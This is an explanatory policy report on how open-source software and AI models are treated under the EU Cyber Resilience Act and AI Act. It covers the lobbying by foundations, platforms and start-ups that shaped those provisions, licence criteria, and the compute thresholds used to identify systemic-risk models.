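Under the July guidance, the company can be both the manufacturer of the edition it sells and the steward of the community edition of the same program. Fermigier welcomes this for software companies but objects that no version of the law grants it and that the Commission can revise its guidance at any time.

His reading of the law is stricter than it needs to be. The definition of a steward refers to support for "specific products", so a court could treat the two editions as separate products and reach the Commission's result from either text. When language versions differ, the EU's Court of Justice also looks at the purpose of a law, and recital 19 expressly includes organisations that publish open source in a business context. A company that relies on the guidance still takes a risk. If the court held that the company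 could not be a steward, the community edition might fall outside the law. But if the court saw that edition as part of how the company makes money, the company would be its manufacturer, with full duties and possible fines.

### Reporting began on 11 September 2026

Manufacturers' reporting duties started fifteen months before their other duties. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines. The reporting duties also cover products sold before those duties started.

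Fermigier says the thermostat company must report an exploited flaw in the date library only if the thermostat contains the faulty code and can run it. Under the July guidance, the 24 hours begin once an initial assessment has given the company a reasonable degree of certainty. ENISA's platform does not yet record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so companies must keep their own evidence of it, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Staff must also type each report into about twenty fields, because the platform opened without an interface for automatic submissions.

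The duty to tell the maintainer about a flaw is in Article 13, which applies only from 11 December 2027, later than the duty to report attacks. Until then, the thermostat company must tell the authorities and affected customers about an attack through the date library, but not the library's maintainer. Most companies would probably tell the maintainer anyway, since they want the library repaired. On a literal reading, Article 24 also applies only from December 2027, so stewards have no duty to report yet.

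### Who asked for what?

A foundation's claim to have caused a change is stronger if someone from open source asked for the change before it appeared in a draft, and weaker if more powerful groups wanted the same change or officials had already planned it.

Officials had planned to exempt non-commercial open source. Recital 10, reproduced in *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), excluded it so as not to hamper innovation or research, and Benjamin Bögel of the Commission defended the same idea at FOSDEM. Among the campaigners, OpenForum Europe wrote that it appreciated the recital's intent, and the Open Source Initiative's *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it’s dangerous for Open Source* recognised that the Commission had tried to make an exception. Mike Milinkovich of the Eclipse Foundation therefore overstated the problem when he told the analyst firm RedMonk (2025)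 that the first drafts "basically didn't differentiate between open source projects and products". The drafts did differentiate between them, but in a way that failed organisations like his.

The campaign is much more likely to have influenced the details of where the exemption ends. In autumn 2022, Aertsen had worried about frequent releases, and Kolkman about paid features and the position of GitHub. Under recital 18, regular releases alone do not make a project commercial. The final recitals also state that how developers finance their work does not affect whether it counts as commercial, and that hosting software on an open platform is not in itself supplying it. These provisions match the objections so closely that coincidence is unlikely.

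But digital-rights groups and companies raised the objections too, alongside volunteers and foundations. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complained that even tiny donations or support income would end the exemption. GitHub proposed wording about a "paid or monetised product" and didn't want technical support, consulting or sponsorship to count as monetisation. The legislators adopted monetisation as the test, but support sold above cost can still count, so GitHub got only part of what it wanted. As a hosting platform, GitHub also had its own reasons to want the rule on platforms.

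The business association APELL (2023) wanted more clarity about services and a better exemption for non-commercial providers, but it accepted that the rules should cover for-profit open-source companies. Van Gulik credits the foundations, companies that use open source, and politicians and officials who "kept open-minded". Because so many groups pushed in the same direction, it isn't possible to isolate what the volunteers achieved.

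In early 2023, the open-source groups asked for exemptions rather than a steward category. The closest proposal came from NLnet Labs and three other non-profits, which suggested exempting projects that met extra security conditions. OpenUK's *Cyber Regulation Report 2026* (2026) credits the category to eighteen months of work by several large foundations, including those behind Linux, Python and Apache, while GitHub rallied opposition to the draft. Rybczynska writes more cautiously that it came after long discussions between legislators and the community. The campaigners probably convinced the legislators that foundations did not fit the existing categories, and the legislators then chose their own solution.

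Van Gulik adds that the legislators tried not to give a free pass to open source controlled by a single company. If so, the July guidance is more lenient than they intended, because it lets such a company be the steward of its own community edition.

Some people in open source did not want stewards at all. Hubert argued against regulating foundations directly, because it is hard to define when a project is organised enough to regulate. He wanted manufacturers to pay for the security of the components they use, perhaps through industry coalitions that would fund audits and improvements.

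The drafts he read gave stewards far heavier duties than the final law does. Stewards would have had to fix vulnerabilities without delay, test security regularly, document the tests and distribute patches securely. Article 24 requires none of this. The reduction is the strongest evidence that lobbying late in 2023 worked, since foundations were then talking to Parliament, the Commission, the Spanish presidency of the Council and about 25 national governments. The drafts already exempted stewards from fines, so that exemption may have been part of the legislators' original idea of a steward.

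The origin of the self-assessment rule is easier to trace. Aertsen complained in 2022 about the cost of outside assessors, and in January 2023 OpenForum Europe suggested exempting open source because anyone can inspect it. According to Aertsen, a Commission official gave nearly the same reason for the new rule at FOSDEM a year later, saying that users and companies can check open source themselves, so no third party has to vouch for it. The rule helps manufacturers, including companies that sell open-source firewalls or operating systems, but not volunteers whose software is outside the law.

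Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), who were outside the campaign, are more reserved about its success. In *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, they note that the proposal was stricter on open source than the final law and conclude that "perhaps" the lobbying succeeded. They also argue that many lobbyists missed two provisions that could make open source more secure: voluntary attestation and the duty to report flaws to maintainers.

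This is partly true, because the public letters were mainly about avoiding duties. But Aertsen had complained to a mailing list of network operators that the proposal did nothing to support open-source work, whether through money, incentives to contribute or relief from liability. Hubert discussed both attestation and the sharing of fixes before the final deal, and wanted to build on them. Both were already in the drafts, so his article can't have been their origin, and it remains unclear who first proposed them.

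Ruohonen and Timmers also cite a later analysis by Hubert, who found the final duties for open-source projects modest and fairly easy to fulfil. They suggest that one of the foundations' warnings, that the law might block the online distribution of open source in the EU, may have been merely an aggressive lobbying tactic. That warning does look exaggerated, but the draft did include duties for stewards that many foundations would have struggled to pay for.

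The foundations are less cautious in their own accounts. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote that its recommendation had been "accepted and implemented". Foundations and unpaid maintainers did avoid responsibility for the CE mark. But OSI had also wanted the law to exclude everything before commercial deployment, and stewards now have duties covering that earlier stage.

On this evidence, the campaign probably determined how far the exemption for open source reaches and how little stewards have to do, but it did not create the exemption. Without detailed minutes of the trilogues, it is hard to tell which negotiator proposed which sentence.

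### What the law left open

Exempting maintainers moves the work to whoever sells the finished product. Debian worried mainly about the smallest of these sellers. A one-person business that sells a home server running Debian counts as the manufacturer of the whole device, including thousands of programs other people wrote. Experts told the Open Source Initiative that such a sale is unlikely to require a CE mark for Debian itself, but the seller still has to assess the server.

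Legislators let very small firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation, required assessors to charge them less, and barred authorities from fining them for sending the 24-hour warning late. The Commission also wrote its July guidance mainly for small firms and included 67 worked examples. But small firms must still meet the underlying duties. Van Gulik cites an estimate that the law will add about 30% to development costs, and a large company can spread this over far more sales than a one-person business can.

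Attestation could have spared small sellers much of the checking. Under Article 25, the Commission may create programmes that let developers, users or manufacturers have an open-source component assessed against the law's requirements. Manufacturers could jointly pay for one assessment of the date library and all rely on it. FOSDEM's talk description *The CRA isn't coming for your open source community* expresses the hope that such programmes will channel support back to open-source projects. But the Commission does not have to set them up, and in mid-September 2026 Fermigier reported that none existed. Without one, every manufacturer that uses the library has to check it separately, and many may send the maintainer the same questions.

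The law also does not require anyone to pay maintainers. A manufacturer must share a fix if it has written one, but it may use the date library for years without contributing money or working time. Some public money may follow. The annex to the European Commission's 2026 communication, *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*, includes an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument", and the Commission plans to measure how many components on an EU list of critical dependencies receive active support from it. A small library would first have to get onto that list. One way authorities could find it is through Article 13(25) of the CRA, which lets them ask manufacturers for the lists of components in their products to work out which open-source software the EU depends on.

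## How did open-source AI developers lobby on the AI Act?

Most of the foundations that campaigned on the CRA did not sign the joint papers on the AI Act. Only OpenForum Europe signed both April 2023 letters, one on the CRA and one on AI. The most active lobbyist was Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, the company has represented the open-source community in the negotiations since the Commission presented the AI Act in 2021.

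GitHub had lobbied on EU law before. In Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access*, its policy manager Peter Cihon called the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive a "wake-up call". Legislators ended up treating websites for open-source collaboration differently from websites that host copyrighted works in that directive, and GitHub wanted a similar distinction for AI.

### From no mention to an exemption with a hole in it

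*Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023) points out that the Commission's April 2021 proposal did not mention open source. Muñoz Ferrandis worked at Hugging Face, whose website is the main place to share AI models. Open-source developers had little reason to mind the omission, because the proposal regulated AI systems, meaning finished applications, and put most duties on high-risk ones. Someone who published a model for others to build on had hardly any duties.

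Developers needed an exemption only once legislators began to regulate the models themselves. In September 2022 the Council was working on a draft that covered "general-purpose AI systems", expressly including open-source ones. The draft's duties would apply even to a pre-trained model that someone else still had to adapt. A researcher who posted a model online with no plan to sell anything might have had to meet high-risk requirements.

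GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper dated 20 October, proposed wording for five changes. The company wanted recitals to state that code and pre-trained models are not AI systems, and the definition of a distributor to exclude websites that host them. It asked for the research exemption to cover sharing code and models, and for the Council to delete its rule on pre-trained models. It also asked for an open-source exemption like the one in the Commission's proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act.

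The Council did not make the two deletions that GitHub wanted. Its December 2022 position still contained the rule on pre-trained models and the words "including as open source software". The position exempted research and development, but the September draft had already done so before GitHub's paper appeared.

In Parliament, the idea of an exemption also predated the paper. On 12 September 2022 the Legal Affairs Committee had proposed leaving open-source AI systems outside the Act until someone put them into service or sold them. GitHub built on this text and on wording that Axel Voss, a German conservative member, was considering. It narrowed the exemption in one respect by adding that the Act should cover high-risk uses even when nobody pays. GitHub argued that a company should not be able to escape the Act simply by publishing its system as open source.

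By 23 March 2023, Parliament's negotiators had a draft that exempted "Free and Open Source AI components", meaning software, models and data, unless they formed part of a high-risk, banned or transparency-regulated system. Putting components in a public repository would not count as placing them on the market, and their developers would not have to help companies that used them. The draft's examples of commercial activity, including paid technical support, came almost word for word from recital 10 of the CRA proposal. OpenForum Europe had criticised this wording in the CRA in January, but there was no comparable opposition to it in the AI Act, and recital 103 of the final Act still treats paid technical support as a way of monetising a component.

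The lobbyists were worried about a different sentence. The March draft denied the exemption to "fundamental general purpose AI models". Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, a letter to Voss and three other members who were negotiating the Act, asked them to delete it before a vote planned for 26 April. Eight organisations signed:

- GitHub and Hugging Face, the two platform companies
- EleutherAI and LAION, research groups that grew out of volunteer communities and publish models and training data
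- Creative Commons, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe and the think tank Open Future

The signatories called much of the exemption's scope "well-reasoned" and accepted duties for commercial and high-risk systems. Their best-known example was EleutherAI, which had published 154 versions of each of 16 models. They calculated that this would mean nearly 2,500 registrations in an EU database. The arithmetic is correct, but the example is exaggerated. The versions were snapshots that EleutherAI had saved while training the 16 models, and a sensible authority would probably have accepted one registration per model.

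Parliament rejected the letter's one request and kept the exclusion. In the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, the exemption did not apply to "foundation models", the new name for these general-purpose models.

### What the coalition would accept for powerful models

In July 2023, during the trilogues, six of the eight organisations published a longer paper, which OpenForum Europe and Wikimedia did not sign. The copy from the research group EleutherAI is titled *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The paper makes five recommendations: define AI components, confirm that publishing them in repositories triggers no duties, have the planned AI Office work with open-source developers, allow limited testing in real-world conditions, and make the duties for foundation models proportionate.

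The signatories explained which of Parliament's proposed duties for foundation models a volunteer project could not meet. A quality management system needs staff who know the law. Developers who train a model on a borrowed computing cluster can't accurately measure how much energy the training uses, because only the cluster's operator has the data. Parliament also wanted documentation kept for ten years, but it was unclear who would keep it for a loose group of volunteers. EleutherAI had existed for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

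These are good objections to particular duties, and the coalition proposed two tiers of duties rather than a full exemption. Every foundation model put into service or made available on the market would have to meet requirements on risk assessment, data governance, documentation and transparency. The remaining duties would apply only to models in commercial use or above a threshold, which the AI Office would set and review. Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* explains why the proposal stopped short of a full exemption: open-source AI can also make harmful uses accessible to more people.

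Under one of the remaining duties, Parliament wanted developers to design foundation models for appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity, and to check this through extensive testing and evaluation. The coalition's proposal would have exempted developers of non-commercial models below the threshold from this duty.

Read literally, the proposal would also have let a developer post the weights of a very powerful model for anyone to download without having any duties. Both tiers applied only when a model was placed on the market or put into service, and the coalition wanted publication in a repository to count as neither. The signatories may not have intended this, since they wrote that models above a threshold merit "additional scrutiny". The legislators avoided the problem in the final Act. Under recital 97, offering a general-purpose model for direct download is one way of placing it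 on the market.

Large companies made some of the same requests. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws on position papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to national governments. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt foundation models that are not on the market. The coalition, which included Microsoft's subsidiary, had also called outside auditors costly and often unnecessary.

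But the two sides differed over training data. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted material used in training, while the coalition said every foundation model should meet it. The final Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content.

The difference in resources was large. The coalition's paper runs to 16 pages. Meta, which had just released the weights of Llama 2, sent governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' working table, with its suggestions in the compromise column. The Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI reported by members of Parliament between January and mid-October 2023. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. The count does not show open-source groups separately.

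### Mistral and the three-government paper

By October 2023 the Council was considering its own tiers, with regular outside checks for "very capable" foundation models. Microsoft argued that the rules should cover only the most capable models, while Google wanted negotiators to reject the extra tier. The Spanish presidency of the Council seemed close to a deal on tiers. But in November, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), France, Germany and Italy came out against comprehensive regulation under pressure from their own AI companies. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

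The three governments set out their position in a joint paper that journalists obtained around 19 November. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that breaking the codes would at first carry no penalties. Developers would have to publish model cards, which briefly describe how a model works and its limits. TechInformed quotes the governments' main argument, that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Microsoft had made much the same argument to the Commission in March.

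Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in spring 2023, was the company most closely associated with the French position. It raised €105 million within about four weeks and released its first open-weight model that September. Its adviser and main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former digital minister. He wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models, although in 2022, while still in office, he had called for more regulation of AI.

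Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes the access that Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, had to policymakers. Mistral representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was founded. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, were invited to dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobbying papers, it argued for regulating uses of AI but not models, and the German government took the same position.

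The Observatory concludes that the two start-ups and large technology companies together captured the law-making process. But it opposes corporate lobbying on principle, and access to ministers does not prove influence over them. France and Germany already wanted their own AI companies, so they may have needed little persuading from Mistral. Still, Polu's remark is unusually direct evidence of influence, because he was boasting about it and had no reason to hide it.

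After a 36-hour session in December, the negotiators agreed on binding duties rather than the self-regulation the three governments had sought. The duties were much weaker than Parliament had wanted, and codes of practice offered a way to meet them. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha praised "significant improvements on the finish line".

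In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that large American companies had lobbied less towards the end of the AI Act negotiations, when Mistral was already making their case. Lobbying less would have made sense for Microsoft even without a secret arrangement.

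### What became of each request

The final Act contains a general open-source exemption and separate relief for open general-purpose models. The table covers the requests in the three open-source papers, and the next section gives the legal details.

| Request | Who asked | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt open-source AI, but not high-risk uses | GitHub, October 2022 | Granted (Article 2(12)) |
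| State that code and pre-trained models are not AI systems | GitHub, October 2022 | Granted for models, but general-purpose models have duties of their own (recital 97, Article 53) |
| Keep code-hosting websites out of the definition of a distributor | GitHub, October 2022 | No express rule; offering components in an open repository is not in itself monetisation (recital 103) |
| Extend the research exemption to sharing code and models | GitHub, October 2022 | Research is exempt before market release; no mention of sharing (Article 2(8)) |
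| Delete the Council's rule on pre-trained models | GitHub, October 2022 | Rule gone, but new duties for general-purpose models took its place |
| No duty to help companies that build on a component | GitHub, October 2022 | Granted, except for general-purpose models (Article 25(4)) |
| Extend the exemption to general-purpose models | Eight organisations, April 2023 | Relief from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk (Articles 53(2) and 54(6)) |
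| Define AI components | Coalition, July 2023 | Description in recital 103, no definition in the articles |
| No duties for publishing components in repositories | Coalition, July 2023 | Partly granted; a download can place a general-purpose model on the market (recital 97) |
| An AI Office that works with open-source developers | Coalition, July 2023 | Office exists; no reserved seat for open source on the Act's advisory forum |
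| Limited real-world testing under the research exemption | Coalition, July 2023 | Refused (Article 2(8)) |
| Basic duties for all foundation models, heavier ones for some | Coalition, July 2023 | Granted in outline, but the dividing line is systemic risk, not commercial use (Article 51) |

### Who can take credit?

The evidence that lobbying had an effect differs for the two parts of the exemption. The general exemption started in Parliament, where the Legal Affairs Committee had a version before GitHub published its paper. Some of the later wording came from the Commission's proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). GitHub probably helped to shape the result, because it asked for a recital modelled on the CRA and Parliament's draft had one five months later. But drafters in early 2023 might have copied the Commission's latest text on open source anyway. GitHub had also been talking to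 legislators since 2021, so it could have influenced the committee's version without a public record.

Neither the Council's position nor Parliament's contained the relief for general-purpose models, so it must have come out of the trilogues. The open-source groups had asked for something like it in April, without success, and again in July. The main new development between July and December was that the EU's three largest economies refused to accept Parliament's rules, which suggests that their governments supplied most of the bargaining power.

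The three governments probably did not supply the idea for how the final Act treats open models. They wanted lighter rules for all foundation models, open or closed, whereas the Act gives extra relief to open models, except the most powerful ones. That is much closer to what the coalition proposed. The sequence of events therefore suggests that the coalition had a workable compromise ready when the governments forced the negotiators to look for one.

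Volunteers mainly supplied the coalition with evidence. EleutherAI and LAION could show that capable models came from outside large companies, and the coalition based its most concrete objections on how these groups worked. Without them, GitHub and Hugging Face would have looked like two platforms defending their business. But the volunteer groups had no campaign of their own comparable to the one on the CRA, and they reached legislators largely through joint papers with the platforms.

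### The 2026 amendment left the exemption almost untouched

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act could have reopened the debate over its open-source provisions. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changes other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the general open-source exemption in paragraph 12. It also keeps the rule that developers of open-source components, other than general-purpose models, need not sign agreements with companies that build those components into high-risk systems.

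The list of things that suppliers must cover in such agreements now names AI models separately from tools and components, which could cause arguments about whether a small open-source model still counts as an exempt component. It probably does, because the exemption refers to "components, other than general-purpose AI models", which makes sense only if models are a kind of component.

Trade associations did much of the lobbying for the amendment. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says that the association had led industry calls for a simpler AI Act since early 2025, and it published detailed recommendations that June. The European AI Forum (2025) asked for relief on behalf of European AI companies and listed "open innovation" among its subjects. Informatics Europe represented universities in its *Recommendations for the EC Digital Omnibus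 Package on AI and Data* (2026), which defended academic and educational interests.

In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organisations and experts asked the EU institutions to reject the amendment altogether. They published it on 15 April, but the institutions went ahead with the amendment in a trilogue deal about three weeks later. The open-source coalition of 2023 does not appear to have published a joint paper this time, and it had less reason to because its exemption was not threatened.

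## What does the AI Act exempt for open-source AI?

The final AI Act has separate open-source provisions for finished AI systems, for components of high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. The provision for systems sounds the broadest but exempts developers from very little. The one for general-purpose models matters more, but it doesn't cover the most powerful models.

### Finished systems and their components

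Article 2(12) exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act, with exceptions. In the 2026 text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exemption does not cover systems placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems. It also does not cover systems that fall under Article 5, which bans certain AI practices, or Article 50, which sets transparency duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

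The exceptions cover nearly everything the Act regulates about systems. The developer of an open-source spam filter is exempt, but a company selling a closed one would have hardly any duties either. Developers of open-source chatbots must still make sure users know they are talking to an AI, and the ban on "nudification" apps has covered open-source ones since 2 December 2026. A program that sorts job applications is high-risk whether or not it is open-source, although the high-risk rules do not apply to it until December 2027. The exemption mainly gives developers of harmless software certainty that they can ignore the Act.

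The Act's definitions give hobbyists some further protection. As in the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), developers make something available on the market only if they supply it "in the course of a commercial activity". A student who posts a hobby program for sorting job applications probably doesn't place it on the market. But if a company puts the program into service to screen applicants, the program falls under the Act. Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models that exist only for scientific research and development.

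Under Article 25(4), a company that builds a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will provide. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If a medical device company builds a volunteer's image-processing library into a diagnostic system, the company has to find out for itself how the library behaves. Recital 89 encourages the volunteer to document the library, but does not require it.

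### The duties that remain for open general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the rules for these models when enforcing them. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count even if its training exceeded that threshold.

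A developer who uploads a model to a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face is the model's provider, and the platform's operator is not. This gives the platforms some of the protection they lobbied for. If a loose group builds a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the work, so the coordinator of a volunteer project could become personally responsible. The provider may also be the group itself, and the Commission decides case by case.

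Articles 53(2) and 54(6) relieve providers of open-source models of three duties:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
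| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and ensuring cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

According to recital 102, a developer who publishes the weights and explains the model's architecture and use has already been transparent. The two copyright-related duties remain because releasing a model under an open licence provides little information about the training data or how the developer obtained it. As part of their copyright policy, providers, whether volunteers or companies, must identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.

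The argument from transparency is only partly convincing. The technical documentation would have described how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. Outsiders can run their own tests on published weights, but they cannot learn from them which problems the developer noticed before release.

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks, in addition to being transparent. According to Recital 112, compliance measures may be harder to carry out once a model is public. The provider of a closed model can add a safeguard for all its users after release, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can ignore the update.

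### What the Commission accepts as open source

An open licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails the Commission's test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses, or restricts use above a certain number of users. An open licence may require people to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same terms.

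The Commission's guidelines also let developers forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the guidelines, which allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing on the same terms. A developer who forbids people to design weapons with the model can probably rely on the first passage because it is more specific, but forbidding anything "harmful" is riskier.

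The developer must publish the model's weights and enough information about its architecture and use for others to work with it. The information on use must cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limits, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. The developer does not have to release training data or training code to qualify for the exemption.

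The provider must not make money from access to the model either. The Commission counts these arrangements as monetisation:

- free academic use combined with paid commercial use
- support that users have to buy to get the model
- hosting the model only on the provider's own website, if the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements
- collecting users' personal data as a condition of access, except strictly for the model's security

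Providers may offer optional paid support and premium versions with extra features, as long as the basic model remains free and usable. Allowing paid support is more generous than the wording of recital 103, which lists technical support among the ways to monetise a component. It also resembles the Commission's later guidance on the CRA, under which maintainers can probably sell optional support without becoming manufacturers. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

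### Who may call a model open source?

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition*. It requires that anyone be able to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data can stay private if the developer cannot legally share it.

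Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, argued that the definition weakens the meaning of "open source" because it does not require developers to release their training data. Meta, which calls its Llama models open source, also rejected the definition and said that no single definition of open-source AI exists.

OSI and the Commission ask for different things:

| Question | OSI's definition | Commission's guidelines |
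|---|---|---|
| Can the licence limit the number of users? | No | No |
| Can the licence forbid dangerous uses? | No | Yes, if proportionate |
| Must the developer publish the training code? | Yes | No |
| How much must the developer disclose about the training data? | Enough to build an equivalent system | A public summary, which closed models need too |
| Can the developer charge for the model? | Yes | No |

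Llama fails both tests because of the 700-million-user limit in Meta's licence. The Commission lists this kind of clause among those that disqualify a licence, though it doesn't name Meta. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images also withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid being the provider in the EU by clearly excluding the EU, and a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. But Meta let Europeans use finished products containing these models, so its exclusion may not have been clear enough.

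Some researchers suspect companies of using the open-source label to avoid scrutiny. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, 2024) compared more than 45 AI systems on 14 aspects of openness, including data, documentation and licences. It found that many supposedly open-source models were open-weight at best, and that many providers withheld information about training data. It called this "open-washing" and warned against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence, especially since the AI Act treats open-source models differently.

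The guidelines address part of this criticism. A company cannot get the exemption just by calling its model open source, and it must summarise its training content whether or not the model is open. But a developer can still qualify without releasing any training data or code, the gap that bothered Liesenfeld and Dingemanse most. The legal benefit is modest for a large company, which can afford to write documentation and appoint a representative. It is more valuable to a small group outside the EU, which might struggle to pay for a representative.

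### Calculating where systemic risk begins

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For most dense language models, meaning models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, the Commission accepts this approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words the developer trains the model on. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameters should change.

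Meta's Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the calculation is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴. This is below the threshold, which a model of that size would reach at about 24 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, with about 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. With a suitable licence, Meta could have claimed the exemption only for the smaller model.

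The models that featured in the 2023 lobbying were far smaller. The largest of the 16 models that EleutherAI used as an example has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²² operations, which is below even the 10²³ threshold that the Commission usually uses to identify a general-purpose model. The Commission raised this threshold from its original proposal after a public consultation, because several of its examples below 10²³ were research models from non-commercial groups.

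Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If Nvidia H100 chips run at half their peak speed, 100 of them need about 23 days for 10²³ operations, and 1,000 need about 234 days for 10²⁵. A volunteer group with donated computing could reach the lower threshold, but the higher one is realistic mainly for companies and governments.

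The computing total used to assess systemic risk includes fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The total excludes tests and failed experiments. When a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the developer can also leave out the computing used to train the parent. A small open model could therefore gain much of a large model's ability while staying well below the threshold.

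### When capable models need less compute

Training compute is a useful measure only if it tracks what models can do. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, even though some were among the most capable available. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so these models may all still exceed it. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains in ability came from better algorithms, not only from more compute.

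Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported a Californian AI law, but since June 2026 it has proposed the EU's figure of 10²⁵ for large developers outside the EU, as IT之家 also reports. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models.

The same could happen at 10²⁵. Even if the compute needed for a given level of ability only halved each year, developers could match the 405-billion-parameter model with less than 10²⁵ operations after two years. Some efficient designs already needed much less compute. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those 37 billion, and with 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the Commission relied on compute alone, it would have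 no reason to treat DeepSeek-V3 as a systemic risk.

The Act gives the Commission other ways to deal with such cases. It can change the threshold without a new law, add other benchmarks, or designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that may qualify. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission counts safeguards as part of managing the risk.

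The legal standard also changes over time because it compares each model with "the most advanced models". An open model that matches the leaders of two years ago may not meet it, even if it can do as much damage as they could. If the Commission designates an open-weight model only after its release, the duty to reduce risks begins when many people already have copies. A threshold that developers can calculate before training starts can identify such models earlier, an advantage that later tests of ability cannot replace. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

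### Modifying someone else's model

People who download open models often train them further. The Commission treats these people as providers only if they significantly change the model's general abilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

A third of the 70-billion-parameter model's original training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. A volunteer who adapts it to legal questions with one billion tokens uses about 4.2 × 10²⁰, or 0.007% of the original compute. Even modifiers who exceed the one-third threshold have to document only their own changes, unless the original model poses systemic risk, in which case they also take on the systemic-risk duties.

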